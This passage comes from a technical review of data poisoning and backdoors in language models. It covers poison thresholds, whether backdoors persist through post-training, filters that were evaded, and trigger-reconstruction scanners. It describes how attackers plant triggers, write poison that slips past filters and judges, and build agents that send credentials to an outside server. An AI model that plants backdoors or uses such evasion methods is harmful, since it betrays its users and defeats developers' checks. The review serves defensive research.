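In fine-tuning too, an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The language-switching backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

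In the formulas that best fit these results, the required number grows like the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size. This double logarithm rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000. The researchers caution that slightly different data could have produced a different formula.

"Near-constant" also applies only while other settings stay the same. On a dataset of 1,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 20 poisoned examples to pass 80% at the highest learning rate tested and 90 at the lowest, so no single safe number holds for every training run.

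The pattern also held for a constitutional classifier, a model that automatically screens chatbot conversations for harmful content. Anthropic (2026) reports that a small, constant number of poisoned examples installed a backdoor regardless of the size of the training set. The poison tended to make the classifier easier to fool in other ways, which testers might notice. However, some additions to the training data reduced this side effect enough that an insider could probably have escaped detection.

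In July 2026 Digital Trends reported on a much smaller experiment, in which Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep poisoned an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Ten fine-tuning examples were enough to make the model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100. Larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

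This shows that one person can do it with few resources, but it is weak evidence of how often ten examples are enough. Measuring that requires a set of test requests, a success rate and results from several models, including unpoisoned ones for comparison. The press account has no success rate. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned fine-tuning, is closer to a controlled study. It also used ten poisoned examples, 1% of the training set, and tested 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The attacks planted a bias, such as mentioning a particular name, in one kind of task. They succeeded 38.8% of the time on average, and in 11 of the 12 models at least one version of the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time.

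Ten examples can be enough, but often aren't. *PoisonForge* found no consistent relationship between model size and vulnerability, so the remark about larger models is doubtful as a general rule, though results for vulnerable code may differ from those for the biases in the benchmark. Its poisoned models stayed within one percentage point of the originals on standard capability tests.

A second demonstration, AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, covered five open-weight models with different architectures. All five behaved normally on the other tasks tested, but inserted a potentially malicious payload into every change they made to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Success on five models makes it less likely that the result depends on one architecture. Because the demonstration set out to build a working backdoor, it doesn't measure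 how often an attacker with a limited number of examples would fail.

In both demonstrations, the person who planted the backdoor also ran the training. Somebody who publishes a poisoned model has the same control and can use as many poisoned examples as they want. Needing only a few examples matters more for a contractor who has to slip them into a dataset that somebody else will check. According to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), there is no public evidence that anyone has deliberately poisoned a widely used open-source model.

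### Whether later training removes a backdoor

Most people use models that have been through post-training, so a backdoor planted during pretraining is dangerous mainly if it survives that later stage. The evidence from 2024 was mixed. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, summarizes experiments in which Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviours. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, three of the four measurably persisted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. One of those three, producing gibberish, persisted even at 0.001%. The fourth behaviour, obeying harmful requests, persisted less strongly.

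In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in a model from Anthropic's Claude family and found that the backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. They used fine-tuning to plant the backdoors, so the result does not directly apply to poisoned web text.

In simple tests by Souly and colleagues, backdoors weakened with further training on clean data. Continued pretraining on clean text slowly reduced the success of the language-switching backdoor. The speed depended on how the poison had been distributed, even though all the models had switched language almost every time at the start. When the researchers put all the poison at the beginning of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed brought success close to zero. They did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training.

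They also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples reduced the attack's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training reduced it to almost zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender, because the training corrected the specific behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who does not know about the backdoor would have no reason to choose those examples.

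Hu and colleagues, whose agent backdoor survived clean post-training, measured its success rate after each training stage. In the largest model, the rate was low after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. A developer who tested only the pretrained model would have seen little sign of the backdoor. The rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The backdoor survived less well in smaller models, where the final rate was 51.9% with 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% with 600 million.

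Poisoned documents that described the behaviour in ordinary prose mostly worked better than ones that imitated a conversation. A filter that searches web text for chat transcripts would miss the prose documents.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, got what looks like the opposite result. They planted a backdoor directly in three models for coding agents, as a malicious publisher would, and then trained the models on clean software tasks. Before this training, the attack worked every time. Supervised fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion model and 7% in the 30-billion model. Reinforcement learning left these figures at 7%, 20% and 8%. Each figure is based on 100 test cases, so a change of one percentage point is a single case.

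The two experiments' results are closer than they appear, because Zhan and colleagues gave the model one try per test case, while Hu and colleagues counted a success if any of 32 tries worked. If each try independently had a 7% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed 90% of the time (1 − 0.93³²). Repeated tries at the same request are not independent, so the real figure would be lower. Even so, a 7% success rate per try is a poor basis for calling an agent safe if it will meet the trigger many times.

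An attacker can also prepare a model so that the attack survives clean training. When Zhan and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter model, the attack still worked 74% of the time after fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning.

The largest of these models solved 33.7% of a standard set of 300 software tasks before the backdoor attack, but its basic poisoned version solved only 6.7%. Anyone who compared that score with the original model's published results would have had good reason to be suspicious, whatever caused the drop. The two smaller models solved none of the tasks even before the attack, so this comparison would not have helped with them.

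Results conflict more sharply on whether preference training deactivates a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the attacker poisons the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these examples (90 in total) made the attack succeed on more than 90% of prompts with the trigger, but clean preference training then deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained on preferences from the same public collection, and their backdoor was almost unaffected.

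One plausible reason is that these preferences are about harmful and harmless answers, so they bear directly on a backdoor that concerns refusals but hardly at all on one that makes an agent issue a command. This would also fit the weaker persistence of the harmful-request backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, and the large effect of teaching models to answer German questions in English. It does not explain everything, since Hu and colleagues' clean data included command-line work, which is where their backdoor acts.

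Evidence on model size also conflicts. Graf and colleagues found that instruction tuning removed more of the poison's effect in larger models. About 40% of the shift towards the favoured name remained in the model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15% remained in those with 709 million and 1.3 billion. Their poison had no trigger and changed a general preference, so it may behave differently from a backdoor. All these models are also small. The largest model pretrained from scratch in the experiments described here had 13 billion parameters and did not go through realistic post-training. Extrapolating either trend to the largest commercial models would be risky.

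### Poisoned preference data

Raters can also plant a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, the attacker swaps the preferred and rejected responses whenever a prompt contains the trigger. The attack changes only the trigger and which response is marked as better. Both responses were already in the dataset, so a filter that checks them for harmful content will find nothing new.

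If the developer trains a reward model on the pairs, the poison reaches the language model through the reward model's scores. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes how attackers can use this route to embed a trigger that works like a universal password. Rando and Tramèr studied the attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023).

According to the same report, direct preference optimization is surprisingly susceptible to poisoning, and simple anomaly detection failed to stop the attacks. The method may be susceptible because it trains the language model directly on the poisoned pairs, without a reward model in between.

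It is less clear how many poisoned pairs an attacker needs. Souly and colleagues note that earlier studies of poisoned post-training, including those on preference data, did not vary the mixture of clean and poisoned data and often reported only the percentage that was poisoned. The near-constant number they found for supervised fine-tuning may also hold for preference data, but the earlier studies don't show whether it does.

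### Poison without the target text

In most of the attacks above, the poisoned data contains both the trigger and the behaviour it should set off, so a developer who knew what to look for could search for them. Bouaziz and colleagues removed this possibility in *Winter Soldier* (2025) with a method known as indirect data poisoning. As Souly and colleagues describe it, the method uses gradients to optimize text so that a model trained on it learns particular responses to particular prompts that never appear in the training corpus.

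A search of the corpus for the planted response would then find nothing, and the model might still produce it. Souly and colleagues conclude that defenders may be unable to rule out a backdoor by filtering data alone. A filter could still stop the attack if it recognized the optimized texts, but it would have to rely on some feature other than the content the attacker wants the model to produce.

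## Tests of checks on training data

A filter can remove poison only if the poison differs from clean data in some way that the filter measures. Each kind of filter therefore assumes something about poison, such as that it is repetitive, reads badly or states something false. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to write poison that violates it, so test results depend heavily on whether the attacker in the test tried to evade the filter.

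### Deduplication and quality filters

Deduplication removes repeated text. To find exact copies, the developer computes a hash of every document and keeps one document for each hash. To find near copies, software splits each document into short overlapping runs of words and discards documents that share most of their runs with another. This process removes the extra copies when an attacker posts the same text on thousands of pages, but it does little when the attacker has a language model reword the text for each page.

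Quality filters, which use simple rules and learned classifiers, catch poison that looks like junk. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested them on material that opponents of AI publish to spoil training data. One source, Poison Fountain, supplies faulty code. The pipeline behind StarCoder2, a family of models for writing code, kept 93.6% of this code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. In an audited sample, 66.5% of the documents were defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards.

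The filters did better against some crawler tarpits, which are programs that feed crawlers endless generated pages. A tarpit called Iocaine produces pages containing only titles, metadata and links. A common set of quality rules accepted 36.3% of these pages, compared with 98.3% of real web text. Another tarpit's pages passed all the simple rules, and the pipelines behind two public web datasets, FineWeb and C4, kept 69.1% and 63.6% of them. Only near-duplicate removal and the learned classifier of a third dataset, DCLM, rejected any. Learned classifiers were also unreliable, scoring some generated text higher than genuine text.

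A developer can also filter text by its source. Graf and colleagues propose removing user comments before processing a page, or filtering them more strictly. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. Removing all comments would block the attack route they studied, even if the malicious comments were well written, but it would also discard all the useful discussion in them. It would not stop a site owner from poisoning the main text.

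### Perplexity and outlier detection

A perplexity filter discards documents whose text is too improbable according to an existing language model. It works well against gibberish. Adding 400 random tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, to a document with 1,000 ordinary tokens and a perplexity of 20 raises its perplexity to about 187. The poisoned documents in the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues contained hundreds of random tokens, so a filter of this kind would probably have caught many of them. But adding only five such tokens to the 1,000-token document raises its perplexity to 20.8, which is well within the range of normal text, so fluent poison with a short trigger would pass.

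Outlier detection extends the idea to features other than probability. The developer represents each training example as a list of numbers, which makes it a point in a space with many dimensions, and discards the points that lie far from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five ways to decide what counts as far:

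- the distance from the centre of the example's class;
- the same distance, measured only along the line between the centres of the two classes;
- how badly a model trained on all the data fits the example;
- how far the example lies outside the main directions in which the data vary;
- the distance to the example's fifth-nearest neighbour.

The attacker could add poisoned data equal to 3% of the clean data, and the defender then discarded the most unusual 5% of each class. None of the earlier attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past these defences, but the attacks they designed with the defences in mind did. These raised the error rate of a spam filter from 3% to 24% and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%.

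The detectors failed partly because they learned what normal data look like from a dataset that already contained the poison. A few poisoned points placed close together are each other's nearest neighbours, so none of them looks isolated. A model trained on the poison may also fit it well, so looking for points the model fits poorly can miss it. Deduplication would remove identical points, but an attacker can avoid this by making small random changes to each one.

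These were simple linear classifiers, and the attacker had considerable advantages, including knowledge of the clean data, the training procedure and the test set. The attacker also aimed to lower overall accuracy, which the developer might notice, rather than to plant a backdoor. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to test a detector than about how often attacks on language models succeed.

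*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested outlier detectors on fine-tuning data, using poison meant to make a model leak proprietary information. The researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones about mathematics and set the detectors to flag 2% of the total. Most configurations found no poison, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious items that are flagged), so a perfect filter scores 1. Because the best detector flagged about as many examples as were poisoned, its score suggests that it found a little over a third of the poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were well-written questions and answers on the same subject as the rest, so the detectors had few differences to detect.

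Other tests have gone much better for the defender. *TraceGuard* (2026) presents a filter for data that combine images and text, which compares how examples rank on several features. Across 19 poisoned datasets, it had a mean recall of 98.4%, with a minimum of at least 90.0%, and a mean false positive rate of 5.4%. Three competing filters had mean recalls of 46.9%, 36.5% and 7.4%. The filter's own developers ran these tests on a fixed set of attacks, so the results show that known poison can be quite easy to find with the right features, but not how the filter would do against an attacker who had studied it.

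### Spectral signatures

A spectral signature is a trace that poison leaves in a model's internal representations, the numbers that a network computes on the way from input to output. The method comes from image classification. If a hidden trigger makes the network give a certain answer, the network has probably learned to represent that trigger strongly, even if it is hard to see in the image. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) describe the steps:

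1. The developer trains a model on the suspect data.
2. For each class, the developer runs every example through the model, records its representation h at an intermediate layer, and calculates the class average h̄.
3. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds the direction v along which the representations in the class vary most.
4. Each example gets a score equal to the size of (h − h̄) · v, its distance from the average along that direction.
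5. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and trains again.

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), which introduced the method, tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. 250 corrupted images were enough to make a classifier mislabel more than 90% of images with the trigger. Removing high-scoring images eliminated many, and often all, of the corrupted ones. After retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within 1 percentage point of a clean model's.

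The method assumes that the poisoned examples share a feature strong enough to dominate the variation in their class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. Each test class had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The test specified which class to search and let the method flag 135 images. For most pairs of categories, the method found none of the poisoned images, and in its best result it found almost half. The poisoned images were not well separated from the clean ones in the model's representations.

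Scale is probably a bigger obstacle for language models. If a share ε of the examples is poisoned and lies at a distance δ from the clean ones along some direction, the poison adds ε(1 − ε)δ² to the variance in that direction. ε is about 5% for 250 corrupted images in one CIFAR-10 class, but only 0.00016% for 250 documents in the largest pretraining set used by Souly and colleagues. To add the same variance, the poisoned documents would have to lie about 170 times as far from the clean ones as the corrupted images do. A developer could raise the poison's share by dividing the corpus into small groups, for example by topic, but only if the poison happened to be concentrated in some of them. Web text has no class labels to guide that division, and the developer would have to pay for a training run before the search could start.

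Poison is easier to check for in fine-tuning, where datasets are smaller and retraining takes little compute. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* studied code models in which poisoning 1% of the training data made the attack succeed every time. Checks are much more likely to detect poison at that share than at a smaller one.

### Comparison with trusted knowledge

Fluent poisoned text that spreads false information might pass all the filters above. A developer can instead check a text's claims against a trusted source, such as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as pairs of concepts and the relation between them. An entry might link a drug to a disease it treats. A program extracts the claims from a text and flags any that have no matching relation in the graph.

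Alber, Oermann and colleagues tested data poisoning with medical misinformation in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. According to NYU Langone, the hospital system where Oermann works, they simulated an attack on the Pile, a widely used training corpus. Replacing 0.001% of the training data with misinformation significantly increased the risk of harmful medical answers. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, puts the increase in harmful completions at 4.8%. A knowledge graph used to check the models' outputs caught 91.9% of the harmful content that poisoned models produced, with an F1 score of 85.7%, which implies that roughly one in five flagged outputs was harmless.

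This check screened the models' outputs, not the training data. The poison stayed in the corpus and the weights, so the screen has to run for as long as anyone uses the model. The same program could in principle screen training documents, but its 91.9% recall may not carry over to web pages, which are longer and more varied than a model's answers to medical questions.

The approach assumes that the poison makes factual claims and that the graph is right about them. It suits medicine because much of the relevant knowledge is already in structured databases. It can't catch a backdoor that makes an agent run a command, because there is no false statement for the graph to contradict. The graph can also be wrong, since people build such graphs from published literature. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, point out that an attacker who corrupts enough of the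 literature could corrupt the graph.

### Review by an AI agent

A language model can read data and judge whether something is wrong with it, without a fixed rule about what to look for. This is the most flexible check, but it relies on the model looking for poison and being able to recognise it.

Gyevnár and colleagues studied agents that were not specifically looking for altered data. They took five real datasets on topics such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered the numbers to support a false conclusion. They added misleading documentation and put the altered datasets in private repositories that looked public, where agents could find them alongside genuine ones. They then gave research questions on these topics to Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7), OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) and Google's Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro). The questions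 came in three versions, from a neutral sentence to a long request for critical analysis, but none mentioned a dataset.

In 450 runs, the agents downloaded the poisoned dataset 84.2% of the time and noticed a problem 6.0% of the time. No combination of agent and prompt exceeded a 14.0% detection rate (7 of 50 runs). In the 27 runs where an agent noticed a problem, it usually blamed an honest mistake, and it suspected manipulation in four. In 49.6% of all runs, the agent's report presented the false findings without any caveat. More critical prompts reduced that share, mainly because the agents were less likely to find or download the poisoned dataset. The agents were not reliably better at recognising it.

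The agents did much better when told what to check. Gyevnár and colleagues gave them a five-part audit: look for papers that cite the dataset, check its downloads and other signs of popularity, run simple statistical checks, compare it with related datasets, and consider whether somebody may have manipulated it. Detection rose to 77.3% of runs, and no report presented the false findings without a caveat. Agents using the audit wrongly advised against a genuine dataset in three cases, a false positive rate of 2.0%. Merely telling the agents to behave like careful scientists raised detection to 30.7%. Rejecting a dataset whenever any of the three agents warned against it would have raised the audit's detection rate to 96%, but presumably would also have increased false alarms.

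The 6.0% therefore reflects whether agents check data unprompted more than how well they can check it. However, the higher figure comes from a static test. The most informative parts of the audit were the comparison with related datasets and the statistical checks, which found anomalies such as impossible values. A careful attacker could avoid impossible values, and download counts are easy to inflate. The agents were also analysing tables for research. An agent choosing fine-tuning data from public repositories would be in a similar position, but text is harder to check for statistical anomalies, and there may be no comparable dataset.

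### Poison that survives filtering and paraphrasing

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the defender far more information than any real developer would have. Their poison consists of short, ordinary answers to ordinary requests, written by a language model instructed to favour a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom. The researchers then discarded every answer that mentioned the target or that another model, GPT-5.1-mini, rated as even slightly favourable to it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief, but models fine-tuned on them often named the target when asked about their favourite religion, country or leader.

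The researchers tested two main filters. One compares word frequencies with those in a reference dataset, and the other has GPT-5.1-mini judge the examples. Each had a basic version, for a defender who knows nothing about the attack, and an informed version. The informed word filter had a clean version of the same dataset for comparison, and the informed judge received a full description of the attack and its target. The table gives the share of examples each filter removed.

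| Data | Word-frequency filter | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Known backdoor with a conspicuous trigger word (basic) | 100% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets (basic) | 4.1% to 5.1% | 0.1% to 1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets (informed) | 4.3% to 5.4% | 1.4% to 5.8% |
| Clean data (basic) | 3.6% | 7.8% |

Both filters removed all of the known backdoor but removed Phantom Transfer's poison about as often as clean data, or less often. The informed judge also caught every poisoned example in two datasets from earlier research while wrongly removing at most 0.07% of the clean ones, so it was not generally a poor judge. The result is less surprising because the researchers had already used GPT-5.1-mini, with a description of the attack, to discard anything suspicious when they made the poison. The test was adaptive in that sense, and a stronger or different judge might do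 better.

Paraphrasing is meant to remove poison without first detecting it. The developer has a language model rewrite every answer, hoping that the harmful signal lies in the exact wording and will disappear while the useful content stays. This should work against rare strings or codes in the answers. Draganov and colleagues rewrote only the answers, so a trigger in the prompts would have remained. Rewriting a pretraining corpus is also expensive, and the rewriting model may introduce patterns of its own.

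Paraphrasing weakened the Phantom Transfer attack considerably but did not reliably stop it. Draganov and colleagues compared paraphrasing with removing a random 10% of the data, across four targets and two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini. On average, the models named the target in 58% of answers after random removal and 36% after paraphrasing. The rate was less than half as high after paraphrasing in four of the eight comparisons, including a drop from 78% to 24% for Ronald Reagan in GPT-4.1 Mini, but it rose from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom in the same model. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which seems too dismissive, although each rate is based on only 50 questions.

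Spectral signatures and three other outlier detectors also failed to stop the attack. This is weaker evidence against those methods, because outlier detectors look for a minority of examples that differ from the rest, and the datasets in the main experiments consisted entirely of poison.

The amount of poison also limits who could carry out this attack. Its success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number: 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. A version with a trigger, which also survived the informed judge and paraphrasing, used a dataset that was half poison. A company that supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset could do this, but a single contractor among hundreds probably couldn't. Adding clean data should also weaken this poison, though it did little against the backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

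### What a given recall costs the attacker

If an attack needs a fixed number of documents, a filter with recall r multiplies the number the attacker must place by 1/(1 − r). For 250 documents to survive the filter, the attacker must place 2,500 at a recall of 90% and 25,000 at 99%. Raising recall from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the attacker's work by ten, as does going from no filter to 90%.

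A check that discards poisoned documents will also discard some clean ones. If the average document has 1,680 tokens, as the poisoned ones did in the experiment by Souly and colleagues, a corpus of 260 billion tokens has about 155 million documents. A check with a false positive rate of 0.1% would discard about 155,000 clean ones. Losing a thousandth of the corpus hardly matters for training, but if people read those documents before discarding them, at a minute each, the review would take around 2,600 hours.

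This calculation assumes that the attack needs 250 poisoned documents, although that figure comes from simple backdoors in models of up to 13 billion parameters. It also assumes that clean documents are as long as the average poisoned one, but real web pages vary greatly in length. It leaves out every other filter in the pipeline. Most importantly, it assumes that each poisoned document has the same independent chance of getting through, and that the attacker doesn't learn from which ones do.

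The last assumption is the least realistic. A filter with 90% recall might catch nine out of ten documents from every attack, or it might catch every document from nine attacks and none from the tenth. In the second case, an attacker who finds the tenth method needs only 250 documents, not 2,500. The second case is often closer to the truth, because documents from one attack tend to resemble each other.

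Testers measure recall on poison they already have, and developers often choose a filter's features because they work on that poison. New poison may lack those features, by accident or because the attacker ran the filter and kept only what passed. The language-model judge in *Phantom Transfer* had a recall of 100% on one attack and at most 5.8% on another. At 5.8% recall, an attacker who needed to get 250 documents past the judge would have to place only about 265. A reported recall is more informative if it is broken down by attack and the tests include kinds of attack that weren't used to build the filter.

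### The advantage of inspecting the data later

Data poisoning gives the defender one advantage, because the attacker has to commit first. In Koh and colleagues' game, the attacker adds poison to the dataset, and the defender then inspects all of it before training. Their attacker knew which defences to expect, but someone who plants text on the web today usually doesn't know which filters a developer will use next year, and cannot change copies that the developer has already saved. A developer can also keep some filters private so that attackers can't test documents against them.

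Graf and colleagues suggest that the developer compare snapshots of the same page from successive crawls and treat new user-submitted text as riskier. A new comment on an old article, for example, would get closer scrutiny than the article itself. This would also flag a lot of ordinary discussion, so it seems more useful for deciding where to apply an expensive check, such as review by a language model, than for deciding what to delete.

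If someone later discovers a backdoor, the developer can search the stored corpus for the documents responsible, remove them and retrain. This is practical for fine-tuning but very expensive for pretraining, and it comes too late for anyone the model has already harmed. The developer must also have kept the data and be able to recognise the poison in hindsight. Even with full hindsight, the informed judge in *Phantom Transfer* missed at least 94% of the poisoned examples.

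## Tests of checks on finished models

If poison gets past the filters, or a developer downloads a model without its training data, the developer can only check the finished model. Ordinary evaluation works poorly for this because the test set almost never contains the trigger. If a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, a test set of 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including it, and an arbitrary string will practically never appear. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example, in which small models learn to answer factual questions correctly even if the user suggests a wrong answer. The backdoored models still answer about 88% of questions correctly without the trigger, so their test scores look normal, but they agree with the wrong suggestion nearly every time the trigger is in the prompt.

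Evaluation catches attacks that badly damage a model's ordinary performance. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in agents based on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. In six configurations with high learning rates, the attack always worked, but the agents completed at most 8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 50% to 69% for the original model, depending on the type of task.

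A more careful attacker can avoid such damage. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes how the company fine-tuned a Qwen model and ran it through an agent harness, the software that carries out a model's tool calls. When a request contained the trigger phrase, the model issued tool calls to collect passwords and other credentials, along with the session transcript, and send them to an outside server. It still behaved normally on ordinary prompts without the phrase. The trigger was an everyday office request, so a victim might well type it without the attacker's help. A tester who tried many ordinary requests would also be more likely to set it off than if the trigger were an arbitrary string. Like the earlier demonstrations, this one shows only that the attack is possible.

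### Scanning a model file for malicious code

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes tampering with a model's code from tampering with its weights. The two need different checks, although people often call both kinds "model scanning".

Some model file formats can run code when someone loads the model. The best-known is pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call almost any function on the machine, including one that runs system commands. A model-file scanner reads the instructions without running them and checks the functions they would call against either a list of dangerous functions or a short list of functions that a model legitimately needs. The first approach misses dangerous functions that aren't on the list, and the second flags harmless files that use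 unusual functions. A scanner can also fail if it interprets a damaged or oddly packed file differently from the program that loads it.

The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing only the weights and their names, types and shapes, so the file contains no instructions to run. However, some models come with a separate Python program that defines their architecture, and that program can still contain malicious code.

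A safe format is also no evidence that the model behaves safely. Converting a backdoored model from pickle to safetensors preserves its weights, so the backdoor still works. The model that Chaos Labs made could pass a file scan in either format, because the harmful command doesn't exist until the model writes it. File scanning is still worthwhile, since malicious files turn up in public repositories, but a clean result only means the scanner found no malicious code.

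### Reconstructing the trigger

To look for a backdoor in the weights, a scanner can search for an input that sets it off. Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019 for image classifiers, searches each class y for a small patch that makes the classifier assign any image to that class. A mask m determines where the patch covers the image, and a pattern Δ determines what it looks like. The scanner adjusts both to minimise

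L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y) + λ|m|

averaged over a set of clean images x. Here f is the classifier, L measures how far its answer is from y, |m| is the size of the mask, and λ sets how much size matters. Moving every image into a class normally takes a large patch, but a backdoor provides a shortcut. The scanner therefore flags a class if its patch is much smaller than those of the other classes.

This works best with a small trigger and a short list of possible outputs. Language models are harder to check because they can write any text, and an optimiser can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that these methods work poorly with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

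*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that tested how well people could search this space using any method. The organisers used poisoned preference data to plant a different trigger in each of five copies of Llama 2, Meta's open 7-billion-parameter model. Each trigger switched off the model's refusals. Participants had to find strings that made the answers as harmful as possible, as measured by a reward model that gives harmful answers lower scores. The average scores of the five models added up to 12.0 without a trigger and −37.7 with the planted triggers. The best of the 12 valid submissions reached −33.4, the second −29.7 and the third −20.4, while five stayed above zero.

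One participant recovered one planted trigger exactly and all but the last character of another. For one model, the winning team found a string that worked better than the planted trigger and shared no tokens with it. A search can therefore expose a compromised model without recovering the attacker's trigger.

The conditions favoured the searchers, who knew that every model had a backdoor and what it did. The organisers had poisoned 25% of the training data, although earlier research found 5% sufficient. Most importantly, the two best teams compared the five models with one another. All five came from the same base model, and the numbers representing a token had changed most in the model whose trigger contained it. This helped the winning team reduce about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates in four of the models. As Rando and colleagues acknowledge, a real defender is unlikely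 to have a set of models like this. A defender who has the clean base model could make a similar comparison, but harmless fine-tuning changes the weights too. The competition included no clean models, so it did not measure a false positive rate.

### Recovering memorised poison

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by getting the model to reproduce its own poison. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models they examined reproduced poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Their scanner has four steps:

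1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects what the model writes under 510 different generation settings.
2. It finds strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts fragments of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each fragment on three signs of a trigger. The rest of the prompt draws little on the fragment in the model's attention pattern, the output becomes more predictable, and the usual output becomes less likely.
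4. It tries the ten best-scoring fragments and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The researchers tested the scanner on 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) whose trigger produced a fixed hostile sentence, and five of the six whose trigger made them write insecure code. In the fixed-output test, it flagged none of the clean models. That is a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about 5% of the time.

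The test was also limited to two backdoors, although it covered 47 models and several methods of fine-tuning. The researchers planted the backdoors in 45 of the models, using one trigger for the hostile sentence and another for insecure code. They downloaded the other two models, which had the same hostile-sentence backdoor.

The scanner can search without knowing the attacker's goal, but its final step needs some measure of bad behaviour. To detect the hostile sentence, it measured how similar the answers to different prompts became. To detect insecure code, it used a program that finds vulnerabilities. Detecting an agent that steals credentials would probably take another measure, which a developer could add but would have to think of first.

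Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their Microsoft scanner with two others, BAIT and ICLScan, on four families of models. BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than their original papers claimed. BAIT found between 43% and 92% of the backdoored models in three families and did not finish within 24 hours on the fourth. ICLScan found between 0% and 67%, even with a description of the exact behaviour to look for. Microsoft's scanner found between 67% and 100%, but its results could also drop when other people test it.

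In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorised poisoned training data in a model they had backdoored themselves, and found only weak signs of it. The backdoors responded to kinds of messages, such as ones with an obsessive tone about a fictional series, rather than to a fixed string, so a scanner that looks for recurring strings has less to find.

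The scanner also benefits because parts of a trigger often work. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful responses. But in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, poisoned models mostly behaved normally when the prompt contained a similar-looking but different trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger.

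Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and it may miss triggers meant to identify copies of a model.

### Reading internal activations

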